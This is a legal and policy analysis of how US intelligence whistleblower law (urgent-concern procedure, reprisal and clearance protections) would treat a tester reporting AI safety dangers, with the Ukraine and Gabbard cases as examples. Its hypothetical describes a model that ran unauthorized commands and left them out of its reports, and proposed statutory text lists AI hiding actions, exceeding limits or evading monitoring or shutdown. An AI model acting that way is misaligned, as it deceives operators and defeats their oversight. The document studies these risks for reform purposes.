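These decisions are poorly suited to AI risks that involve a small chance of an enormous disaster. A risk analyst would multiply the probability by the number of deaths and might conclude that even a 1 percent chance was intolerable. The court did not explain how to weigh the factors against each other, and its sentence about improbable conditions seems to set a minimum probability that severity alone cannot overcome. The rulings interpret the Whistleblower Protection Act, but inspectors general would have good reason to follow them when applying the same phrase in 50 U.S.C. 3234. If they don't, an intelligence employee usually can't ask a court to make them.

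### Five concerns under both tests

The table applies when the program is part of an intelligence activity and the worker has reasonable evidence. If the program is not part of an intelligence activity, none of the five is an urgent concern, but the answers about reprisal are broadly the same under the statutes for other workers.

| Concern | Urgent concern? | On the list for reprisal protection? |
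|---|---|---|
| Someone falsified evaluation results | Yes | Yes |
| The program skipped a mandatory test | Yes, if the omission is serious | Yes, if a federal law, rule or regulation required the test |
| The program protects model weights poorly | Probably | Yes, if it breaks a security rule; otherwise arguable |
| A model deceives its testers | Arguable, but the stronger case is for yes | Arguable; depends on the evidence of likely harm |
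| Development is too fast | No | No |

Falsified results are the simplest case. Knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime, so the worker does not have to show that the model is dangerous. If the false results reach Congress and concern an intelligence activity, they may also fit the separate category for false statements to Congress. Fraud can be hard to tell from poor judgment. A colleague who discards failed runs as "invalid" may have a defensible reason, so the worker should first find out what the test plan allowed.

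Whether a worker can report a skipped test depends on what made the test mandatory. If a regulation required it and the omission is serious, the report meets both the definition of urgent concern and the standard for reprisal protection. Executive orders appear in that definition but not on the list for reprisal protection, so a worker who relies on one should look for the regulation that implements it. A requirement that exists only in a team's own plan is a weaker basis than either. Some rules let an official waive a test. If the waiver is lawful, there is no violation, though the worker could still argue that the untested model is dangerous.

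A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Poor security for the weights looks like a "deficiency" that is a matter of national security, and since the 2023 amendment it doesn't matter whether the weights are classified. Reprisal protection is less certain. The statute for intelligence contractors expressly includes evidence that a colleague accessed or shared classified information without authorization, but poor security alone is not evidence that anyone did so. To call poor security a danger to public *safety*, the worker must explain who would steal the weights, what they could do with them and whom that would hurt, and each step makes the harm sound more speculative. An agency employee may do better to report the poor security as mismanagement.

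Suppose the evaluator has evidence of deception and writes that the model "shows concerning signs of deceptive behavior and may not be safe." That is close to the Senate report's example of general criticism. She could instead write that in 14 of 200 runs the model sent commands that its instructions did not allow and left them out of its report, that a unit will start relying on those reports next month, and that an unreported command could direct fire at the wrong place. This resembles the body armor case, in which a designer compared a product with field conditions. The manager can still object that the tests were artificial, and the strength of that objection depends on how closely they matched real use.

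Secrecy makes this harder for her, since she may not know the mission. The reasonable-belief standard helps a little because it depends only on facts she knew or could readily find out, so her lack of access to a mission plan doesn't count against her. But without the plan, she may be unable to say who could get hurt or when. She should report what she knows, list the facts she could not obtain and identify the office that holds them, so that an investigator with the right access can get them.

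A belief that development is too fast fails both tests, however well informed the worker is, because it is an opinion about public policy and identifies no particular harm. The concern may become reportable if the worker can point to a consequence of the speed. For example, if managers cut a test team from four people to two and the smaller team then missed a failure in a model already in service, the worker's complaint would look much like the one about the parkway.

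### Should policy disagreements stay out?

There is a good case for the exclusion. Officials who answer to the president and Congress must make decisions under uncertainty, and someone on their staff will usually disagree. If everyone who lost an argument could take it to an inspector general, decisions would never be final, and investigators would have less time for crime and concealment. The Federal Circuit recognized this difficulty in policing, Chambers's field. Almost any choice about police funding leaves some part of the public less safe, and the court called balancing those risks "a quintessential management decision." In classified work, each report also means more people handle the secret.

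AI safety concerns are often hard to classify as reportable because they rest on disputed forecasts and involve no broken rule. Two competent researchers can read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model will behave the same way in the field. A manager who prefers the optimistic forecast can then call the dispute a policy matter. Researchers also disagree most where the science is newest, so a rule that discounts debatable warnings gives staff the least protection when they warn about risks that officials understand poorly.

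The problem looks worse in DeVine's summary of current practice, which excludes "policy disputes, or management disagreements" from protection altogether. That exclusion is broader than the one for urgent concerns, which mentions only public policy, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2008 ruling on danger. An official who uses the summary as a checklist could reject a warning because the employee's manager disagrees with it.

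On balance, the exclusion should cover questions such as how fast to build or which missions should use AI, but not claims about what a system does. Congress drew this distinction for most civil servants in 2012, when it amended the Whistleblower Protection Act to exclude communications about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that they reveal one of the listed wrongs or dangers. The definition of urgent concern has no such exception.

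### Definitions that would close the gap

A drafter could start by adding a sentence to the definition of urgent concern. The following is a proposal and has no legal force:

> A dispute about what an AI system has done, what it is likely to do, or whether a test could reveal a hazard is not a difference of opinion concerning public policy, even if an official considered the dispute when making a policy decision.

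This would stop a manager from turning a factual warning into a policy disagreement by making a decision about it. The inspector general would still have to find the problem serious and the complaint credible.

The danger category needs a larger change, because the worker currently has to trace a path from a technical finding to someone's injury. A second provision could read:

> Substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security includes documented evidence that an AI system an agency uses or plans to use has hidden material actions from its operators or testers, exceeded its authorized limits, evaded monitoring or shutdown, or become open to theft through an identified weakness. Anyone judging how likely the harm is shall also consider how large it would be, and a low probability alone shall not rule out protection.

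The final sentence covers unlikely catastrophes. Adding national security, as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also do, covers stolen weights. Evidence of deception would qualify without a mission plan. A general belief that development is too fast would still not qualify, because it concerns no documented event.

The word "material" limits which omissions can be reported. Language models often leave steps out of their summaries, and most omissions are harmless. Without that limit, inspectors general could receive a complaint about nearly every model an agency tests. Even with it, they would need technical staff to tell an important omission from a trivial one.

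Another option is to set a higher threshold for harm. Sayidali and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic, by which they mean more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They consider the federal phrase broader and better suited to uncertain AI risks. They are right about severity, since a danger to a handful of soldiers can qualify under federal law. But the Chambers rulings are stricter about likelihood than Sayidali and colleagues suggest, and a new AI law that copied the federal phrase without further explanation would adopt the same strict standard.

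Neither provision would help staff of non-intelligence programs use the urgent-concern procedure. Congress could extend the definition to cover "an intelligence activity or a classified AI program," but it would also have to change who may use the procedure and where the reports go. Urgent concerns now go only to the intelligence committees, not the armed services committees.

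## Taking a classified report to an inspector general and to Congress

Under the ICWPA, a worker with an urgent concern can send it through an inspector general to the congressional intelligence committees. If every official meets the statutory deadlines, this takes at most three weeks. An intelligence employee's May 2025 complaint about the Director of National Intelligence took more than eight months to reach the committees. Congress had set no deadline for the step that caused most of the delay.

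### The procedure and its deadlines

The worker first takes her complaint to an inspector general, either the ICIG or her own agency's. She cannot put the classified parts in ordinary email or discuss them on an ordinary phone, so she sends them through a classified network or hands them over in a secure room. She should write that she is reporting an urgent concern and intends to inform Congress, because the ICWPA procedure is for people with that intention.

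According to DeVine, the inspector general then has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint is credible. This judgment is preliminary and does not require proof of the allegations. The inspector general sends a credible complaint, with the supporting material, to the head of the agency, or to the Director of National Intelligence in the ICIG's case. The recipient has seven days to forward it to the committees and may add comments. The inspector general must tell the worker about each action within three days of taking it.

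| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The worker files the complaint |
| 14 | The inspector general decides whether it is credible and, if so, sends it to the agency head |
| 17 | The inspector general tells the worker |
| 21 | The agency head forwards the complaint to the intelligence committees |
| 24 | The inspector general tells the worker |

If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible, fails to report it or reports it inaccurately, the worker may contact either committee directly. She must first notify the agency head, through the inspector general, that she intends to do so, and she must follow the agency head's directions on protecting classified material. The statute sets no deadline for the agency head to give those directions.

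An agency head with a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general. The inspector general then sends it to Congress through the Director of National Intelligence or, for the four defense intelligence agencies, through the Secretary of Defense. DeVine cites two statutory provisions for this safeguard, which cover the CIA's inspector general and those of other agencies. Neither covers the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), who reports to the Director even when the complaint is about the Director.

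### The evaluator's report on the clock

As long as the evaluator's customer is an ordinary Pentagon office, she cannot use this procedure, and no official has to judge her report within 14 days.

Suppose instead that the NSA signed the contract and that analysts will use the model to turn intercepted messages into warnings for troops. She files with the ICIG on January 11, 2027. The ICIG has until January 25 to decide whether her report is credible and until January 28 to tell her its decision. The Director then has until February 1 to forward the report. If the program manager has scheduled the model to enter service on February 8, the committees have one week to act before it does.

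The ICWPA doesn't suspend the deployment in the meantime. The committees can't order the agency to stop it either, but they can demand a briefing, hold a closed hearing or threaten the program's budget. The evaluator should therefore put the deployment date at the top of her report.

Two weeks is also too short for an inspector general's staff to repeat her tests, so they will probably read the records and interview a few people. She should attach the logs of the 14 runs in which the model hid its actions if she lawfully can. If she can't, she should say exactly where the logs are and who controls them.

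She could file with the NSA's own inspector general instead. DeVine explains that the inspectors general of the four defense intelligence agencies act for the Pentagon's inspector general and have seven days to pass a complaint on. The safest assumption is that these seven days are added to the other deadlines. But someone who files at one of these agencies may tell a member of either intelligence committee that she has filed and when, which gives the member a reason to ask questions if nothing arrives.

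### Where a report can stop

If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible, the evaluator can take it to Congress herself, but only if the inspector general has determined that it raises an urgent concern, according to the Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026). Without that determination, she could still make a protected disclosure to an intelligence committee under 50 U.S.C. 3234, but no official would have a duty to carry the classified report there. She should therefore use the statute's own words to argue that her complaint is urgent.

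The agency head's security directions can indefinitely delay a direct report to Congress. Some caution is reasonable, since a complaint may name a source or describe an interception method that few people know about. But the agency head may be the person the complaint would embarrass.

The Director can also prohibit the ICIG from starting or completing an investigation if the Director decides this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The Defense Secretary has a similar power over the Pentagon's inspector general. A Director who uses this power must send the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days, so using it would draw attention to the complaint. An official who wanted to bury a report would attract less attention by delaying the security directions instead.

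Executive privilege is the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress and the courts. In August 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, concluded that the privilege can extend to private advisers. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* lists three conditions. The communication must relate to official presidential decision-making, involve or reflect communications with the president or his direct advisers, and be confidential. The evaluator's test logs would normally fail the first two. A memo describing how the president approved the model despite her findings might meet all three. She should put any such memo in a separate annex so that a privilege dispute doesn't delay the test evidence.

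Secrecy rules can also limit who in Congress sees the complaint. Agencies brief some intelligence only to the "Gang of Eight," the two parties' leaders in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. For the most tightly held military programs, the Defense Secretary may brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees. These limits are a particular problem for a report about AI, because a senator with ten minutes and no technical adviser will struggle to judge whether 14 failures in 200 runs matter. The evaluator should ask a security officer whether she can write a summary at a lower classification so that more committee staff could read it.

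The whistleblower cannot ask a judge to correct a missed deadline or a bad decision by any of these officials, because the bar on judicial review covers every action taken under the procedure.

### The Ukraine complaint

The best-known ICWPA case began with a phone call on July 25, 2019, in which President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden and his son. The administration was withholding military aid to Ukraine at the time. An intelligence official who had not heard the call but had learned about it from colleagues filed a complaint with the ICIG, Michael Atkinson, on August 12.

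Atkinson took the full 14 days and found the complaint urgent and credible. On August 26, he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, who had until September 2 to forward it to Congress. Maguire instead consulted the White House counsel's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, partly because the complaint described a president's conversation with a foreign leader, which might be privileged.

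In an opinion dated September 3, the Office of Legal Counsel told Maguire that he didn't have to send the complaint to the committees. At the time, an urgent concern had to involve an intelligence activity within the Director's responsibility and authority. The office reasoned that a president's diplomatic conversation was not such an activity and that the president was not a member of the intelligence community. It thought an allegation of crime should go to the Justice Department. The department's Criminal Division reviewed the call as a possible campaign finance violation and decided not to pursue the matter.

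Atkinson disagreed because he considered countering foreign interference in elections one of the Director's most important responsibilities. On September 9, he told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without describing its contents. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, subpoenaed Maguire four days later, and newspapers soon reported what the complaint was about. The committees received it on September 25, 44 days after the official filed it, and the public saw a declassified version the next day. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. That April, Trump dismissed Atkinson, telling Congress that he no longer had full confidence in him.

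The office's reading of the words "responsibility and authority" was defensible. Its assumption that an agency head could reopen an inspector general's decision was a greater danger to later complainants. Nearly 70 inspectors general objected in a joint letter in October 2019, warning that employees would stop using the procedure if the agencies they complained about could block it.

Congress sided with the inspectors general in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2022, enacted in March 2022, which gave them "sole authority" to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. Later that year, Congress removed the wording about the Director's authority. If both changes had been law in 2019, Maguire would have had no statutory ground for withholding the complaint, although the White House could still have claimed executive privilege.

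The complaint reached Congress largely because Atkinson told the committees about it while his superiors were still refusing to send it. The 2022 amendment helps a worker whose inspector general agrees that her complaint is urgent. If he disagrees, nobody else in the executive branch can overrule him on that question.

### The complaint about Director Gabbard

On May 21, 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint with the ICIG about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The employee alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that lawyers in Gabbard's office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department. Several newspapers traced the complaint to an NSA intercept in which two foreigners discussed someone close to Trump. The Associated Press could not immediately confirm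 those reports (*Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*, 2026).

Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, first determined that the complaint would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether it was credible. After receiving new evidence, she wrote on June 9 that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. Her office closed the case that month. The details come from a letter by her successor, Christopher Fox, which *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) summarized.

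The employee still wanted to go to the committees and needed security directions from Gabbard's office to do so. By Fox's account, the inspector general's office asked for them at least monthly from June. When Fox took over in October, Gabbard's general counsel told him that the complaint's complex classification had contributed to the delay. The employee had accused that same legal office of failing to report a crime, and the ICIG procedure had no rule for passing the matter to someone else.

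Gabbard approved the handover on January 30, 2026. On February 2, the day the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence, Fox hand-delivered it to Congress, where members of the Gang of Eight and some of their staff could read it but not keep a copy. The employee had filed it 257 days earlier. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* attributes the wait to disputes over classification, a government shutdown and turnover in leadership.

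Gabbard denied withholding the complaint. In a post quoted in Martina's *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*, she argued that the 21-day limit applies only when the inspector general finds a complaint "both urgent AND apparently credible." She wrote that she first learned on December 4 that she had to provide security directions and then took "immediate action." Days before her post, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told reporters that it took six months of negotiation to get the complaint. Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, read it and remained concerned about its contents and the delay. Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House committee, agreed with the inspectors general that the complaint wasn't credible and called the publicity an attempt to smear Gabbard.

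Gabbard has the better argument on the 21-day limit, because Johnson never found the complaint credible and so the seven-day deadline for forwarding it never started. But that finding also gave the employee the right to approach the committees directly, and Gabbard's office took more than seven months to explain how. Gabbard may not have known about the requests personally, but her office did, because the inspector general kept asking and the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, complained to the office in a November letter that he shared with both committees. Crawford's description of Johnson as a "Biden-era" inspector general is misleading, since she made both findings in June 2025, when Trump was president.

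Fox wrote that he would probably have found the complaint not urgent, in which case he would not have referred it to lawmakers. According to CBS News, one of his reasons was that his office had closed the case in June 2025 and taken no further steps. That is a poor test of urgency, because the office's own inaction does not show that the problem was minor. But if Fox had reviewed the complaint first, the 2022 amendment would have made his judgment final within the executive branch.

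After the handover, Bakaj told CNN that he still had no directions for sharing the complaint with the full committees and that officials had raised concerns about executive privilege. When he offered to brief some lawmakers or their staff, the Director's general counsel warned him in a letter that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified information. The general counsel wrote that he might have other ways to appear before Congress, "but this is not it." The warning was legally plausible, but it came from the office that controlled the permission he needed.

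Gabbard left office in June 2026 (Bolt, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI*). Her departure did not set a deadline for giving the next complainant security directions.

### How often staff use the procedure

An intelligence workforce of well over 100,000 made only ten ICWPA complaints in the Act's first ten years. Managers no doubt resolved some problems informally. But the Act did not protect staff from reprisal in that period, which gave them a good reason to keep quiet, so the low number doesn't show that the agencies had few serious problems.

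The ICIG reports to Congress on its work twice a year, but later totals also need careful reading. Its hotline receives all sorts of complaints, so an increase in calls would not show that more people were using the ICWPA. For a classified AI program, it would be more useful to know how many staff raised an urgent concern, how many of those concerns reached the committees, and how long each one took.

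### The removal of inspectors general

Inspectors general now have the final word on whether a report is urgent, so who holds the job matters a great deal. On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 of them by email, citing "changing priorities." Those dismissed included the inspectors general of the Defense and Energy departments, which run much of the government's classified technical work.

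The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, with detailed reasons specific to that person. Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate them, partly because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again. The requirement therefore delays a removal and makes the president explain it, but does little to prevent it.

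Supporters of the dismissals argue that inspectors general are executive officials whom an elected president should be able to choose. The president does nominate them, but they are supposed to investigate his appointees. The ICIG was not among the 17, although an acting official was running that office when the Gabbard complaint arrived. Acting officials can be as independent as permanent ones, and nothing in the public record shows that Johnson decided the case to please anyone. Still, an acting official who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid upsetting the White House, and the evaluator would have to trust that person with her report.

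### New controls on contact with Congress

The administration has also tightened control over how agencies and companies deal with Congress. In October 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered almost all of the department to coordinate contact with Congress through its legislative affairs office. Anadolu Agency's *Pentagon centralizes all congressional communication through single office* (2025) reports that they exempted the inspector general and wrote that staff would keep their whistleblower protections. Their warning against unauthorized contact concerned personnel "acting in their official capacity," according to the text quoted in CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress*. An engineer who reports a danger on her own behalf should therefore avoid presenting it as her office's position.

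The contractor directive of November 2026 is Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). Trump signed it less than three weeks after Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order's purpose as protecting executive privileges from "congressional overreach."

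Trump's order makes contractors report congressional requests and withhold privileged communications. His stated reason is that agencies will otherwise be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors" (quoted in FedScoop). That concern is relevant to AI testing, because evaluators do better work when the agency tells them about the mission. But the order is much broader than the problem. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) points out that it doesn't define a congressional request or distinguish a staff member's informal question from a subpoena. Taft's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026) notes that it also gives companies no way to challenge a decision that something is privileged.

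According to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026), the order doesn't require a company to get permission to appear before Congress, and agencies have discretion over whether to punish a company that disobeys it. Annual spending laws forbid agencies to enforce nondisclosure agreements that don't preserve a person's right to communicate with Congress.

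The order could still expose the evaluator. If a committee reads her report and asks her company for the test logs, the company must immediately notify the White House and the contracting agency, and the program manager will soon be able to guess who complained. The committee could avoid this by asking the inspector general to obtain the logs. The outcome is less clear if a committee staff member sends the evaluator a follow-up question, since a cautious company might tell its employees to report every contact. She should ask the committee at the outset to communicate with her through the inspector general.

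On November 16, White House Counsel Will Scharf directed federal agencies to get White House approval before their employees agree to testify before Congress, according to Mayer Brown. A committee that wants to question a government tester about a complaint might therefore have to negotiate with the White House first.

The National Law Review predicts that committees in the new Congress will ask contractors' staff for tips and advertise ways to send them. This could mislead people in classified work, because classified information should not go through a public web form or telephone line, even if a committee invites people to use it. A worker in a classified program should use such a channel only to ask for a secure meeting, without describing the program.

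### Repairing the route to Congress

The simplest reform would be a deadline for security directions. A drafter could propose this rule:

An agency head who receives notice that a complainant intends to contact an intelligence committee must give the complainant security directions within seven days. If the agency head does not, the complainant may deliver the complaint in a secure facility chosen by that committee's security staff.

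This would have put the Gabbard complaint before Congress in the summer of 2025. The agency would still choose how to protect the information if it acted in time. Congress could also require the inspector general to tell both committees, in unclassified form, whenever an urgent-concern complaint arrives. Atkinson did something similar on his own initiative in 2019, but a future inspector general may be less willing to.

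Others would let staff go straight to the committees. In 1998, the Senate voted 93 to 1 for a bill to allow this. President Clinton's Justice Department objected that the Constitution gives the president, as commander in chief and head of the executive branch, authority over national security secrets, and that Congress therefore could not let employees disclose classified information without his permission. Congress settled on the ICWPA's route through an inspector general. When Clinton signed the law, he maintained that it did not limit his power to control disclosures.

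The executive's position has some support in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court traced the president's authority over classified information primarily to the Constitution. A practical argument for it is that an employee who knows only part of an operation may not realize that one detail in her complaint would identify a source.

Defenders of direct access reply that *Egan* was about whether a tribunal could review the denial of a security clearance, and that the Court left room for Congress to legislate on the subject. They also point out that the Constitution gives Congress power over military spending and the regulation of the armed forces, which it can't use sensibly without knowing what the programs do. The ICWPA records Congress's view that no law requires staff to get permission before giving the intelligence committees classified evidence of wrongdoing.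 No court has settled the dispute. The replies are persuasive for disclosure to committees that already handle the government's most sensitive secrets, but less so for a right to tell any member of Congress. A deadline for security directions is easier to defend than either, because it leaves the agency a chance to protect the information.

Protecting a complainant's identity is difficult. Inspectors general may not reveal who complained without that person's consent unless disclosure becomes unavoidable in the investigation or a Justice Department official needs the name to decide on a prosecution. DeVine notes that these rules bind only the inspector general, not a journalist or a member of Congress who learns the name. During the Ukraine dispute, Trump demanded to know who the whistleblower was and shared a Twitter post that named someone. Congress could extend the duty of confidentiality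 to every official who handles a complaint and penalize violations. It would probably have to exempt its own members' speeches in the chamber, which the Constitution protects. Even a strict rule would not help much if the complaint described tests that only four people had run.

The most direct reform for inspectors general would be to let a president remove them only for misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court might not allow it. In 2020, it struck down a similar limit on removing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A more modest option is to make the process depend less on any one inspector general. If an inspector general decides that a complaint is not urgent, the complainant could ask a panel of three other inspectors general with the necessary clearances for a second decision within 14 days. If the president removes an inspector general, the law could require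 the office to give the committees a list of all pending urgent-concern complaints within a week. The panel would expose the secret to more people. For a complaint like the evaluator's, it should also include someone who can read a test log.

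## What happens when the employer retaliates

Suppose the evaluator reports the danger to the right official and is punished for it. If her company fires her, she can file a claim, but in intelligence work the agency makes the final decision. If the government takes away her security clearance, the courts will usually refuse to consider whether that was justified. And if investigators decide that she mishandled secrets while preparing her report, she may face criminal charges.

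### How Congress and the president added protection

The ICWPA contained no remedy for reprisal, so Congress and the president had to add one later. DeVine traces the first general ban on reprisal to the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2010, which also created the ICIG. Officials could not punish someone for complaining to the ICIG, unless the person knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true. But Congress did not say who would hear a reprisal claim, what the employee had to prove or what she could win.

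President Obama answered some of those questions in PPD-19 in October 2012. He banned reprisals through security clearances as well as through jobs, and required agencies to set up a review in which an inspector general investigates the claim. An employee who lost could ask for a second review by inspectors general from outside the agency. Congress enacted the two bans in July 2014, in Title VI of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2014, so a later president could not remove them just by withdrawing the directive. Intelligence Community Directive 120, first signed the same year, set out how agencies should carry out PPD-19 and required them to train staff in it.

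Congress amended the law again in March 2022. Threats now count as reprisals, and a report doesn't lose protection because the worker made it in the normal course of her duties. The second change helps the evaluator, since writing test reports is her job. Congress also deleted the word "gross" from the "gross mismanagement" standard for intelligence contractors' employees. The current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* protects them when they report ordinary mismanagement, just as it protects agency staff. Older copies of the statute still contain the stricter wording.

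### Following a claim through the agency

Assume again that the NSA signed the contract. The evaluator files her report, and two weeks later her company moves her from model testing to updating user manuals at the same salary. She still has a claim, because the ban covers any significant change in duties as well as dismissals, demotions and bad evaluations.

The evaluator takes the claim to the NSA's inspector general, who investigates whether her company moved her because of the report. If it did, the inspector general recommends a remedy to the agency head, who may decline it. PPD-19 lists reinstatement, back pay, attorneys' fees and compensatory damages among the possible remedies. These suit a civil servant better than the evaluator, because the NSA director can reinstate an NSA employee but does not run the evaluator's company.

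The burden of proof matters a great deal because an employer can nearly always find another reason for what it did. In ordinary civil service cases, the employee has to show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the decision, often by showing that the official knew about it and acted soon afterwards. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Congress told the president to enforce the intelligence ban consistently with those procedures "to the fullest extent possible," which leaves room for an agency to argue for a lower standard. DeVine writes that an agency can defend either a personnel decision or a clearance decision by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its account is more likely than not. But the provision he cites covers only clearances, so an employee contesting a dismissal should not concede that the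 lower standard applies.

If the evaluator loses, she can ask the ICIG to convene an External Review Panel, but the ICIG may refuse. Under the U.S. Code, a panel consists of the ICIG and two other inspectors general, whom the ICIG picks from a list of 11. Neither of the two may review a decision by his own agency, but the ICIG decides for himself whether a conflict of interest requires him to step aside. The list includes the inspectors general of the Defense and Energy departments. The president dismissed the holders of both posts in January 2025.

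In December 2019, Congress wrote the panels into statute and gave each one 270 days to finish. DeVine repeats the earlier limit of 180 days, which came from PPD-19. A panel can only recommend a remedy, and nobody can make the agency head adopt it. She has 90 days to give the recommendation "full consideration" and report what she has done about it. If she doesn't answer, the Director of National Intelligence must notify the president.

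Neither ban applies if the agency simultaneously terminates the employee under one of several national security powers, such as the CIA director's power to dismiss staff in the interest of the United States, and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days. Few summaries mention this exception. The U.S. Code's notes show that Congress amended it in December 2025, but only to correct a cross-reference. The powers apply to government employees, so the exception would matter more to an NSA tester than to the evaluator. The committees can ask questions after receiving the notice, but the employee doesn't get a hearing as a result of it.

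### The same claim outside intelligence

The evaluator would have a stronger claim if an ordinary Pentagon office had signed the contract, or if that office employed her directly.

| | NSA contractor's employee | Pentagon contractor's employee | Civil servant under the 1989 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The agency's IG | The Pentagon's IG | Office of Special Counsel |
| Who decides | The agency head, possibly after a panel's advice | The agency head, then a federal district court | Merit Systems Protection Board |
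| What the employer must prove | Not settled | Its case by clear and convincing evidence | Its case by clear and convincing evidence |
| Can she go to court? | No | Yes, after a denial or 210 days without a decision, with a jury if she wants one | Yes, on appeal from the Board |

If the Office of Special Counsel closes a civil servant's case or has not acted on it within 120 days, she can bring it to the Board herself. An administrative judge then hears witnesses and can order a remedy that binds the agency.

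The Board had too few members to decide appeals from January 2017 to March 2022, and it lost its quorum again for part of 2025. President Trump also dismissed the Special Counsel and a Board member that year. Still, an employee with a strong case can get an enforceable order from the Board, which an intelligence employee cannot get anywhere.

### Losing a clearance

An employer can get rid of a tester in a classified program without firing her if she loses her clearance. She then can't enter the building or read her own test logs, and the company has no work to give her. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence employees, testified in 2006 that for many of them a clearance "represents their life plain and simple," because losing it shuts them out of their field. An AI researcher has more options than most, since commercial laboratories would probably hire her. But she couldn't take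 her evidence with her or go back to classified testing, so the program would lose the person who knew most about the problem.

*Revoking Clearances on a Whim Hurts Whistleblowers and the Rest of Us*, from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), claims that many whistleblowers have lost clearances through retaliatory investigations begun on a pretext. The tactic is easy to use because almost anyone who handles secrets for years makes small mistakes, such as leaving a document on a desk. A manager who wants to punish a whistleblower can report a mistake that he would have overlooked in someone else.

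The main obstacle to challenging a clearance revocation in court is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Egan worked as a laborer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a clearance because of criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and then fired him because his job required a clearance. He asked the Merit Systems Protection Board to decide whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the Board had no power to do so.

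The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether a person might someday reveal secrets. An official grants access only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and so should refuse when in doubt. At a Board hearing, the agency would have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, so doubt would favor the employee. The Court did not think Congress had meant to reverse the standard in this way, and it considered outsiders poorly placed to second-guess the official's prediction.

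The Board can still review the agency's procedure. According to FEDweek, it may ask whether the agency really revoked the clearance, whether the employee got enough information to respond, and whether a transfer to a nonsensitive job was feasible. But in 2000, the Federal Circuit held in *Hesse v. Department of State* that the Board could not consider a claim that an agency had suspended a clearance to punish whistleblowing.

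*Egan* can also defeat claims against private companies. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes a retaliation claim by a former employee of the contractor Raytheon under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government. The Navy had withdrawn the access to classified information that the employee's job required. A federal appeals court refused to hear the claim because it could not judge Raytheon's conduct without also judging the Navy's.

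That ruling could weaken the evaluator's greatest advantage, her right to sue her company under 10 U.S.C. 4701. If the program manager has her clearance revoked before the company dismisses her, the company will argue that it dismissed her because she lost her clearance, and a court may decide that it can't review why the clearance was revoked.

Courts have allowed a few challenges to retaliation involving security clearances. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed a discrimination claim against coworkers who, out of a retaliatory motive, gave security officials information that they knew was false. A court can judge a deliberate lie without judging the security decision. President Trump revoked Zaid's own clearance in March 2025, and that December a district judge blocked the revocation because it was probably punishment for representing people whom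 the government opposed. Both rulings help people whose opponents were careless, but an agency that reports a true but minor lapse and follows its usual procedure would be much harder to challenge.

### What the clearance statute offers instead

Congress created a substitute for court review in 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), which bans officials throughout the executive branch from using clearance decisions to punish protected disclosures. It also covers contractors' employees, so the evaluator can use it whichever office signed her contract. A civil servant may need to pursue two claims at once. A government leaflet, *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, directs clearance claims to the agency's inspector general, while most federal employees generally take complaints about other reprisals to the Office of Special Counsel.

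Protection here also depends on who receives the report. The clearance ban lists reports to inspectors general, to supervisors, to the Director of National Intelligence, and through the urgent-concern procedure, but it doesn't list reports to members of Congress. A separate provision says only that nothing in the ban authorizes action against someone who lawfully informs Congress, which is a weaker basis for a claim. If the evaluator wants to write to a senator, she should first file the same report with an inspector general.

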